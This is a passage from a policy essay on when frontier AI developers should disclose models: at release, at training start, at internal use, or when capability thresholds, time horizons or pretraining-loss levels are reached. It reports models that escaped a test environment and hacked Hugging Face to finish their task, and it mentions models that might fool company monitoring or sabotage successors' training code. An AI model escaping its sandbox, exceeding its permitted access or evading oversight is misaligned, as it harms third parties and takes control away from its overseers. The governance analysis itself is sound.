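The paperwork probably costs too little to have this effect. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took many hundreds of hours of expert time, but that expense is trivial next to the revenue from a frontier model. Embarrassment could be a stronger deterrent. CDT noted that companies may see describing a model's hazardous capabilities as a risk to their reputation, and that the incentive to avoid doing so grows as models become more capable. A company can avoid the embarrassment by not releasing the model. In the known cases from 2026, though, developers said they held models back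 because of the danger, and Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in detail even though it wasn't selling it to the public. If the duty also covered strong internal models, a company could no longer avoid disclosure by withholding a model, so the commenter's point counts against duties that apply *only* at release.

### When partners get the model first

Mythos Preview also shows how hard it can be to say when a release happens. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that its developer initially didn't release for public use at all. Anthropic wrote in the model's card that it had decided to "release the model to a small number of partners", but wrote in a footnote that "the model has not been released".

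The undisclosed period under a release trigger depends heavily on how the rule defines "release". The table assumes that the developer publishes on the last permitted day.

| What counts as release | Date for Mythos Preview | Days from first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| First access for outside pilot users | Before 7 April 2026 | Fewer than 42 |
| Start of the announced partner programme | 7 April 2026 | 42 |
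| General sale of a model in the same class | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | 105 |
| General sale of Mythos Preview itself | None | No duty |

The last definition is the easiest to exploit, because a developer could serve a few hundred large customers indefinitely without ever having to publish a card. Counting a sibling model's launch closes part of this gap, but then someone has to decide which models belong to the same class. That was easy with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share their weights, but it would be harder with two models that share only a training method.

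Companies can also sell products built on a model without selling access to the model itself. Only vetted users can access Mythos 5.1 directly, but it also powers Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. A rule based on direct access might treat Mythos 5.1 as unreleased, even though thousands of companies could be relying on it. A sensible definition of public release would also count products built on a model.

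The broadest rule would count any access by anyone outside the company as a public release, including access by outside evaluators. If a developer had to publish whenever it gave a model to METR or a government institute, it would have a reason to delay outside testing until just before launch. A better rule would probably count the first time outsiders use a model for real work, with an exception for testing. Under that rule, the deadline for Mythos Preview would have been no later than 7 April.

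The exception would need to define testing narrowly, because developers use the word loosely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, reports that during "prerelease testing" the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A partner that used an early copy this way would be using the model for real work, even if the contract called it testing.

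## Disclosure when training starts or internal use begins

A model can do harm outside the company while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), the models had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material for completing their test. OpenAI called the incident the first known cyberattack by an autonomous AI.

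Hugging Face had announced the attack a week earlier without identifying who was behind it. OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July and published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The public heard about the attack promptly because the victim was another company, which noticed it and disclosed it. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI to tell them.

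A release trigger would not have required OpenAI to disclose anything about the unreleased model. An internal-use trigger might not have either, because OpenAI was testing the model rather than using it for real work. If disclosure had been due at the start of training, a regulator would at least have known that the model existed. One incident isn't enough to show how often unreleased models cause harm, but the problem is not confined to one company. Anthropic also recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview.

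### Before and during training

The start of a training run is the earliest disclosure trigger anyone has worked out in detail. In Seoul in 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to assess the risks from their models throughout development, including "before and during training" where appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They would share the more sensitive details with trusted recipients, such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) sets out what companies could disclose under these promises before a run begins.

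Much of Belfield's list describes the training run: when the company expects it to start and finish, how much computation it will use, what kinds of data go into it, and where the chips are. The company would also forecast how capable the model will be and whether it will come near a risk threshold. The remaining items are plans for monitoring the model during training, protecting it from theft and sabotage, and testing it afterwards. In the testing plan, the company would name the internal and outside teams and state how many weeks they will have.

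Developers need all this information to plan a run, so writing it down takes little work compared with the training. Government testers could use the dates to reserve staff, and security agencies could help protect the data centre before there is anything to steal. Outsiders could also check later whether the company had followed its plan, for example whether it had promised its outside testers six weeks and then given them one.

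Belfield also suggests comparing the items with one another. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's ability and the computation and data used to train it. If a company forecasts only modest ability from its largest training run ever, a regulator has good reason to ask questions.

This check is useful but can easily miss a jump in capability. Scaling laws work best for pretraining, but much of a model's skill comes from reinforcement learning afterwards. Anthropic attributed the jump in Mythos Preview to human research, which a regulator wouldn't have seen in the figures for computation and data. A notice given before training can only forecast how the finished model will behave.

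Companies may object that rivals could use the dates to time their own releases. Belfield takes this seriously and would give some details only to governments. For example, a company could say publicly that its security meets its commitments and tell the government privately which standard it has reached. Belfield is less worried about revealing where a model is trained, because the largest data centres are becoming hard to hide and satellite images often show how they get their power.

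Recent announcements suggest that developers don't always keep training dates secret. Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed its next training run to January, and Deutscher reports that OpenAI's leaders described a similar delay the same day. Announcing a delay makes a company look careful, though, and both companies might be less open about a run they had brought forward.

### At the start of internal use

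By the time staff start using a model, the developer can report test results as well as forecasts. Stix and colleagues would therefore have the developer finish the system card before internal use begins and give it to staff cleared to use the system and to selected government agencies. The public would not receive it at that stage, so the rule would end the undisclosed period only for those agencies.

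Amodei's first principle for legislation would require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would also have to disclose serious incidents attributed to the model and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators, regulators or both. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported compulsory risk assessments for commercially released models, so the principle extends that position to models that customers may never see.

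Because this is mainly a duty to assess, it leaves the date of publication open. An assessment must come before the danger starts if it is to influence the company's decision, but publishing it some weeks later does not make it any worse. A company could therefore meet the duty to assess on the day staff get the model and still not publish the results for months.

An assessment that nobody outside the company reads is of little use, however, because a company eager to use its new model has a reason to judge it leniently. Stanton quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he would let the government block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. Officials can hardly use that power unless they see the assessment in time.

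The incident duty would help in cases like the Hugging Face attack. It depends on what a model did, so OpenAI could not have avoided it by pointing out that the model was unreleased or being tested. But the duty takes effect only after something has gone wrong.

| Proposal | Event | What the developer prepares | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Before a frontier training run | Plans and forecasts | Home government, with a less detailed version for the public |
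| Stix and colleagues | Before internal use | System card | Cleared staff and selected agencies |
| Amodei | Start of training, and again at internal use | Risk assessment | Evaluators or regulators, for sensitive information |
| Delaney and colleagues | Internal use of a riskier system | Safety case, within 14 days | Regulator |

Once a model is in internal use, Charnock and colleagues would have the developer explain how it is related to the company's public models, for instance whether it is a fine-tuned version of a product. They also ask for scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering. The developer would also report what share of its internal inference, the computing spent on running models inside the company, goes to these internal models. A sudden rise in that share could mean that the company is handing more of its research to AI.

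The company would also state whether the model typically works without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days, which uses are forbidden, and roughly how many employees have access. It would report whether it had tried to get the model to fool the company's monitoring.

Charnock and colleagues pick out four disclosures that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them
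- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones
- which safety measures apply to the internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The last one is the least familiar and possibly the most valuable. A model that edits the code used to train its successor could pass on a flaw or sabotage the work, and a benchmark score would not reveal either. A fall in the review rate from 90% to 20% in one quarter would be worth knowing about, even though a 90% rate would not prove that the reviews were careful.

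Charnock and colleagues concede that some of this information could help competitors. Figures on computing power might reveal a new training run long before release, and rivals who learn that a company has shifted resources to automated research may speed up their own. They suggest publishing rounded or summary figures and, in some cases, telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. They expect most of the burden to come at the start, when a company has to compile an inventory of its internal models, though a company probably needs that inventory anyway.

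### When internal use begins

A rule triggered by the start of internal use needs a way to determine when that use began. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, separate internal deployment from development by asking whether the system is operational, meaning it performs tasks and generates value inside the organisation. This test works less well in practice because developers rarely finish a model, hand it to staff and then leave it unchanged.

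**Continuous updates.** Developers release public models in distinct versions because customers want a product that behaves the same way from week to week. Kwon and Casper point out that this constraint doesn't apply to internal systems. A company can keep training them on its own data, connecting them to other systems and splitting off new variants. Internal use can also start before training ends. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". If each variant triggers a report, the developer may have to write dozens about models it soon discards, but if only the first one does, a much stronger successor can go unreported.

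Delaney and colleagues would cover only internal systems that are riskier than the developer's released ones. A system can be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes its motives harder to check. They give the example of a method that lets a model reason in strings of numbers instead of human language. Fixing a bug or adding a single tool would not count.

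Charnock and colleagues note that tying reports to changes in risk avoids the need to choose a point in the model's life for reporting. That is an advantage, but the developer has to judge whether the risk has changed. The first report also needs a set date, because until then there is no baseline for judging change.

Developers often test a model by giving it jobs that they need done. A sensible way to distinguish testing from use is whether the company keeps the output. A company that adds the model's code to its own software is using the model, even if it calls the exercise a test, while one that scores the answers and discards them is only testing. This distinction determines when a report is due, but not whether the activity is safe. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during what OpenAI described as a test.

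**Use by other AI systems.** Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses "internal deployment" to cover everything from light use by staff to handing whole jobs to AI workers. In the latter case, there may be no human user whose access would trigger disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe set-ups in which one AI system decides which others to call on. An older model could then pass work to a new one before any employee had used it, which would not trigger a rule based on staff access. The company's logs would still record the call, so a rule can count use by the company's AI systems as well as by its staff.

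Even with these points settled, a rule-maker has to choose how much internal use is enough to trigger disclosure. The table adds dates to the example of the model released on 1 June 2027. Suppose pretraining starts on 1 November 2026 and 20 engineers begin using the model for their work on 8 February 2027. All staff get access on 22 February, and on 15 March the model starts running experiments for its successor with little supervision.

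| Trigger | Date | Days before public release | How a developer could avoid or postpone it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 November 2026 | 212 | Keep training an existing model instead of starting a new one |
| First staff access for real work | 8 February 2027 | 113 | Describe the work as testing |
| Company-wide access | 22 February 2027 | 99 | Exclude one department |
| Automated AI research | 15 March 2027 | 78 | Keep a human nominally in charge |

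Company-wide access is an attractive trigger because granting it is a deliberate decision. Anthropic ran a 24-hour check of Mythos Preview just before wide internal use, so its decision already had a date and a procedure. But a developer worried about a model, or wanting to keep it secret, would restrict it to a small team. The most dangerous models could therefore be the least likely to trigger disclosure, which seems a fatal flaw in this definition.

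A trigger based on automated AI research targets the use that could speed up progress the most. But ordinary engineering at an AI company is mostly AI research. The first 20 engineers given access will probably ask the model for help with training code on their first morning, so the trigger would fall on the same date as first staff access. A later date requires a threshold for autonomy, such as how long the model works without direction. Anthropic's new waiting period also creates a usable date, since the company must record when it first allows a model to work on its successors.

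California and New York instead have provisions on models that a company uses "extensively" in-house. Kwon and Casper note that neither state defines the word.

First access is the best of these options if the rule also limits which models it covers. It comes early, and access logs make it easy to date. Its main drawback is that it would cover many experimental models, but Delaney and colleagues propose a comparison with public models that would exclude most of them. The trigger would then be the first time staff or company systems use a model for work the company keeps, if that model is riskier than anything the company has released.

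### Rush and resistance

Greenblatt considered triggers of this kind in August 2025 and rejected them, at least for the period before AI greatly speeds up AI research. He accepts that, in principle, they have the advantage of making the developer meet the requirement before the model can do any harm. But he expects them to cause a worse rush than the one he criticises at public release. He also expects the details to get more complicated as companies train and use models in more complicated ways. The difficulty of determining when internal use begins supports this second point.

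His worry about rushing is most convincing when the developer must finish a document before anyone can use the model. Engineers at a competitive company will want a better model on the day it is ready, and the company loses research time every day they wait. The people writing the system card that Stix and colleagues propose would be delaying their own coworkers. Anthropic's flawed one-day check of Mythos Preview is a reason to take the risk of rushing seriously.

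The objection is much weaker against a rule that applies once internal use begins but gives developers some time to report. Under the scheme of Delaney and colleagues, staff can use the model while the safety team writes the report, and the team can cite expensive evaluations from a recent report if they are still valid. The depth of the report also depends on how much the risk has grown. However, the model can be in use for up to 14 days before a regulator sees the full argument for safety. Requiring a short check before use and a fuller report within two weeks would probably be better than either rule alone.

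Greenblatt's other practical objection is that companies would resist disclosing information about unreleased models, particularly if their competitors didn't have to. He thinks they would object less if the duty covered only internal models far ahead of the public ones.

Amodei, who heads a leading developer, now wants the law to require an assessment at exactly these points, which is more than Greenblatt seems to have expected. But Amodei's rule would bind every frontier company, which removes the competitive disadvantage Greenblatt had in mind. Amodei also wants the sensitive parts to go to evaluators or regulators. Companies could accept all of that and still oppose a duty to tell the public about an unannounced model.

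Early disclosure to a regulator is ordinary in some other industries. Kwon and Casper point out that American drug companies must submit trial plans and results before and during testing, and that inspectors at nuclear plants have live access to monitoring data. Both industries have had decades to adapt, and neither changes its products every few weeks. But the comparison weakens the argument that regulators should not examine a product before it goes on sale.

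### Relying on evidence from an earlier model

Greenblatt's alternative is to use results from one model as evidence about the next. If a developer reports every quarter, or within a month of each release, some new models will go into use before it reports on them. He thinks this is acceptable as long as progress is slow and continuous and the safeguards have a buffer, meaning they should be strong enough for any model the developer has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, and ideally within six.

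Anthropic's safety framework at the time relied on earlier results, since it tied stronger security to tests before release. Greenblatt thought this was fine as long as the resulting security standards applied early enough to leave a margin.

In rough terms, the argument holds while

rate of progress × time since the last assessed model + any jump above the trend ≤ buffer

Progress of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index amounts to 7 points in six months. If a company's safeguards have a 7-point margin and its models stay on that trend, it can go six months between assessments. When such a company releases modest improvements every two or three months, evidence from the previous model is good enough, and a report on every internal version would add little.

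If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the same 7-point margin lasts three months. A company could restore the six months by building a 14-point margin, but it would then have to design safeguards for models much further beyond any it had tested. Greenblatt acknowledges that a buffer stops being feasible if AI greatly speeds up progress, and says that reports would then have to be more frequent. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that that point is getting closer.

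Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview within 19 days of the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models usually gain about 0.7 points in 19 days on the company's own version of the index, but the final Mythos Preview scored an estimated 8 points higher than Opus 4.6. The early version may have scored lower than the final one, but an 8-point jump would use up a full six-month buffer (6.8 points on Anthropic's trend) in less than three weeks.

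It's also doubtful that Anthropic had such a buffer in cybersecurity, where it mattered, since it held back the Mythos class until June for lack of strong enough cyber safeguards. Those safeguards protect against misuse by customers, not against the model itself or the company's staff, so they are an imperfect guide to internal safety. Still, a company with a six-month margin would not have needed about three and a half months to catch up.

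The formula treats risk as if it rose with general ability, but a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. A helpful-only variant, for example, is riskier than the product it comes from but has about the same skills. A new training method can also change how a model behaves when it meets an obstacle, so reassuring results from its predecessor may no longer apply. Delaney and colleagues require a new safety case if a model's means, motive or opportunity to do harm has increased. Greenblatt's buffer covers increases in means much better than increases in motive or opportunity.

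The argument needs a recent assessment, and under a release trigger, a pause in releases means no new assessments. Suppose that Anthropic's November 2026 system card were the last assessment available and that the company's safeguards had a 7-point margin. The margin would run out around May 2027 at the old rate of progress, or around February 2027 if the rate has doubled. Both dates are probably too late, because Anthropic already had an unreleased research version of Claude in November. The company could update the starting point by assessing a newer internal model, whether or not it released that model.

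## Disclosure when a capability is first reached

FAI's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (October 2024) suggests that a developer should inform the public when it first observes that a model has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by the developer's own safety plan. This duty would apply whether or not the developer had released or used the model. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, wrote the proposal together. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed a few weeks earlier, but both thought the public knew too little about AI development to debate it properly.

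The developer would disclose only that it had reached the capability, and it could keep the method secret. Ball and Kokotajlo suggest that the US government's AI Safety Institute could share this information without naming the company. This would give the company little anonymity, since they list only four companies doing the most advanced research. But a hospital or software firm preparing for a new threat needs to know that the capability exists more than it needs to know which company has it.

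In April 2025, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer, Duan and colleagues made a related proposal in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. Developers would have to quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge or grow because of capabilities developed through AI-accelerated research. The duty would cover models that only the company's staff use. At the time, American and British government testers assessed models only before external deployment, so a fast advance inside a company could have caught them unprepared.

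Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that developers should tell the public too, because disclosure closer to discovery gives people more time to prepare. That time matters most when other developers are likely to reach the same capability soon, since withholding a model doesn't stop a rival from training a similar one.

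On 1 March 2027, a test first shows that the invented model has a threshold capability. If the rule allows 30 days, the developer must disclose by 31 March, which is 62 days before the public release. Postponing or cancelling the release doesn't change that date.

The 30-day rule might have made little difference for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had the model by 24 February 2026. If a test that day had shown its hacking ability, the deadline would have been 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic announced the model. The rule matters more for a company that would otherwise say nothing until it had a product to sell.

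Any such rule needs a measurement that can show when a model has reached the capability. Several existing measurements might serve, but all were designed for other purposes.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Ball and Kokotajlo chose the developer's own safety plan, which is convenient because most large developers already have one. The thresholds in these plans also concern the dangers that governments most want to hear about. A typical threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon.

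The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer might test for this. Novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it. The developer measures how much access to the model raises their success rate.

Suppose each group has 40 people, and eight succeed without the model and 14 with it. The success rate rises from 20% to 35%, a gain of 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about −4 to +34, so the developer can't rule out that the model gave no help. A cautious developer would treat this as a warning, while one that preferred not to disclose could call it inconclusive. Four times as many volunteers would make the interval half as wide, but such trials are slow and expensive.

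Safety frameworks also contain few thresholds. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). Requiring disclosure only when a model first reaches a level would therefore produce at most six disclosures, however many models the company trains. Once a model has reached High in biology and chemistry, a successor could be far more dangerous without reaching Critical, and it would trigger no new disclosure in that area.

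Developers often know more about a model's capabilities than whether it has crossed a threshold. Transformer reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that their models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts make bioweapons, and that Google had said Gemini might reach its critical level for cybersecurity within months. A rule that requires disclosure only after a model crosses a threshold would not require any of these warnings, although they give officials more time than a later announcement would.

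The wording of capability definitions can also make it hard to tell whether a model meets them. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who couldn't tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's definition of "high risk" and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Developers also write and revise these definitions themselves, so under Ball and Kokotajlo's rule the company with the laxest plan would have the least to disclose.

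### Combined benchmark indices

A single benchmark becomes less useful as a disclosure trigger once models score near its maximum, even though a benchmark score looks more objective. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, when the exam came out in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by giving correct answers. A disclosure rule based on MMLU would have been useful for only a few years.

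Combined indices avoid this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the method, explains that it relies on item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In its simplest form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The values for all models and benchmarks are fitted together, so a model doesn't need to be tested on every benchmark, and new benchmarks can replace old ones without breaking the scale.

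A rule-maker could then require disclosure at regular steps, such as every five points. On the trend of 14 points a year, a developer would report about every four months. If the rate doubled, it would report about every two months, with no change to the rule. Epoch AI found a change nearly that large in April 2024, when growth in the best score sped up by about 90%.

The scores are uncertain, though. Epoch AI estimated 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with an interval of 159.0 to 164.9, and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. If disclosure were required at a score of 162, only Fable 5 would have triggered it, although the two models are practically indistinguishable on this scale. Each interval is about six points wide, or roughly five months of progress.

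Outsiders also can't score a secret model, so the developer would have to do it. According to *Epoch AI*, a companion page to the notes on the index, Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores don't match Epoch's. A common threshold would need a common set of tests, and someone would have to keep those tests out of the training data.

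A biosecurity official can't work out what to prepare for from a general score, even a perfect one. A small model trained specifically on virology could be dangerous without scoring near the top of the index. An index is therefore better for detecting a general jump in ability than for detecting a particular threat.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has the advantage of being measured in a unit that people understand. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each of its tasks, which mostly involve software and research, and times human experts on the same tasks. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is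 50%.

Mythos Preview reached the top of the range METR could measure. According to The Decoder, METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR had too few very long tasks to be more precise. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated the time horizon at 87 hours by extrapolating from other evidence about the same model. It also noted that Mythos Preview had completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

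If a law had required disclosure at a time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, nobody could have said with confidence whether Mythos Preview had reached it. METR's interval spans a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. That is almost a year and a half of progress at the long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months, and more than nine months even at the faster pace of 2025, when the horizon grew about sixfold in nine months.

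One of the method's creators expected this kind of problem. In a note METR (2026) published in January, he wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. The method was meant to estimate the slope of a trend over several orders of magnitude. It is weakest at judging whether one model has passed one point, which is how a disclosure rule would use it.

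A model with a 40-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for a week. Nor can a company safely hand it every task under 40 hours, since some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more. Horizons also vary by subject. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and to time, and models keep improving until the tasks can no longer measure their limits. The law could also require disclosure once the developer *cannot rule out* that the model has reached the threshold. Under that test, Mythos Preview would have triggered disclosure at a 40-hour threshold, because the interval extended to 55 hours. Anthropic took this approach with safeguards in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

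### How much AI speeds up AI research

If the main worry is that models will rapidly build better successors, it makes sense to measure that directly. One possible threshold is the point at which AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as when losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. A regulator could easily ask research managers about this every quarter, but their answers would be guesses, because no company will remove its agents or lay off half its staff to find out.

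More careful measurements still depend on what counts as research. Suppose that a ten-hour coding job takes four hours with a model's help, including the time spent writing prompts, waiting and checking the output, so coding is 2.5 times as fast. If coding makes up 40% of a researcher's working time and nothing else speeds up, the same research takes 76% as long (0.6 + 0.4/2.5), which makes it only 1.3 times as fast overall. A company could report either number, but only the coding figure would exceed a threshold of 2.

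METR's note adds that a time horizon alone is not enough to calculate the speed-up, because the speed-up depends on how people spend their time when they work with AI. Measuring that requires detailed records, such as coding logs or screen recordings. Halving the number of times a person has to step in also does not necessarily halve the work, because the remaining failures may be harder to fix.

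The alternative is to look at results by measuring how fast the company's models are improving. Anthropic's rate of improvement recently doubled, and METR's researchers attributed much of that to help from AI itself. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of improvement doubled in a similar way in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, and few people credited coding agents at the time. Anthropic's doubling might be the same one-off gain, a year later.

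This objection is serious. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the non-public evidence has several plausible interpretations. If experts with unusual access to a company can't be sure how much AI is accelerating its research, a legal duty that depends on a precise figure will mostly produce disputes. A rule could instead require the company to report raw indicators, such as how much code its models write and the length of the tasks they handle alone, whenever one of these changes sharply.

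### Pretraining loss

Developers closely guarded their pretraining loss figures until late 2026. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers calculate the loss as the average of −ln p on text the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity expresses the same result on another scale (perplexity = e^loss), and people in the field often use the two terms interchangeably.

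OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and admitted that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the 0.76 model about 47%.

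Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. He also called for shared norms on how to evaluate such models by the time developers first use them, including "shared transparency standards". Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the full passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

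Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and shared the company's own loss curve. He welcomed the proposal but listed three drawbacks, summarised in *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. A developer can make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

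Kaplan's main evidence is a comparison of the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's index. The approximate losses below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points, more than a year of progress on Anthropic's earlier trend. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses but different scores, at 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and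 o3 to reinforcement learning.

Pachocki and Kaplan discuss limits on development. Neither proposed using loss to trigger a duty to disclose, and some of the objections to using loss are weaker when it triggers only disclosure. A limit can delay a company by months, which gives it good reason to shift its effort to reinforcement learning, but a company would be unlikely to redesign its training programme to avoid writing a report.

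A loss trigger would also apply very early. If the invented model's loss fell to 0.70 on 10 January 2027, during pretraining, and the developer had 30 days to report, the report would be due by 9 February. That is one day after internal use begins and 20 days before the test that shows a threshold capability. Developers already monitor loss throughout pretraining, so a company couldn't easily claim never to have measured it.

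But the report would reveal little about what the finished model can do. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how quickly publicly downloadable reasoning models improve when the underlying model's loss stays the same. With loss held fixed, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best scores for such models (interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, about half of their progress could happen without any change in loss. Ivanov isn't sure it is, especially if a cap on loss limited companies to improving their models through later training and more computation during use.

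Loss can also change quickly when general capability doesn't. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line to the OpenAI data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A rule requiring a report each time loss fell by 0.02 would have required one about every 11 months before the change and every seven weeks after it. METR's capability measures showed no matching change. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

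The sudden fall in loss may also have a mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits with earlier data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Mowshowitz's blog, observes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A disclosure trigger based on loss would therefore hardly have fired throughout the rise of reasoning models.

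Comparing losses between companies is even harder, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a second company splits the same passage into 1,300 tokens and its model predicts the passage equally well, the total is still 900, but the average is 0.69, which is in the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. This is a practical problem, since Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A regulator could mostly solve it by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and having every company use the same test passages.

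Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would easily spot that trick, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think most egregious cheating would be discovered. They worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new tokeniser or a training method that predicts several tokens at once. They still favour Pachocki's proposal because companies could start with an imperfect standard and improve it.

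The exchange also produced some unusually early disclosure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. Pachocki's chart also included an unreleased OpenAI model. If the dates on Anthropic's chart show when the models first existed, the public learned the November model's score within about five weeks and the August model's after three to four months. No law required either company to publish these figures, and both could stop at any time. They published them to support their arguments about pacing.

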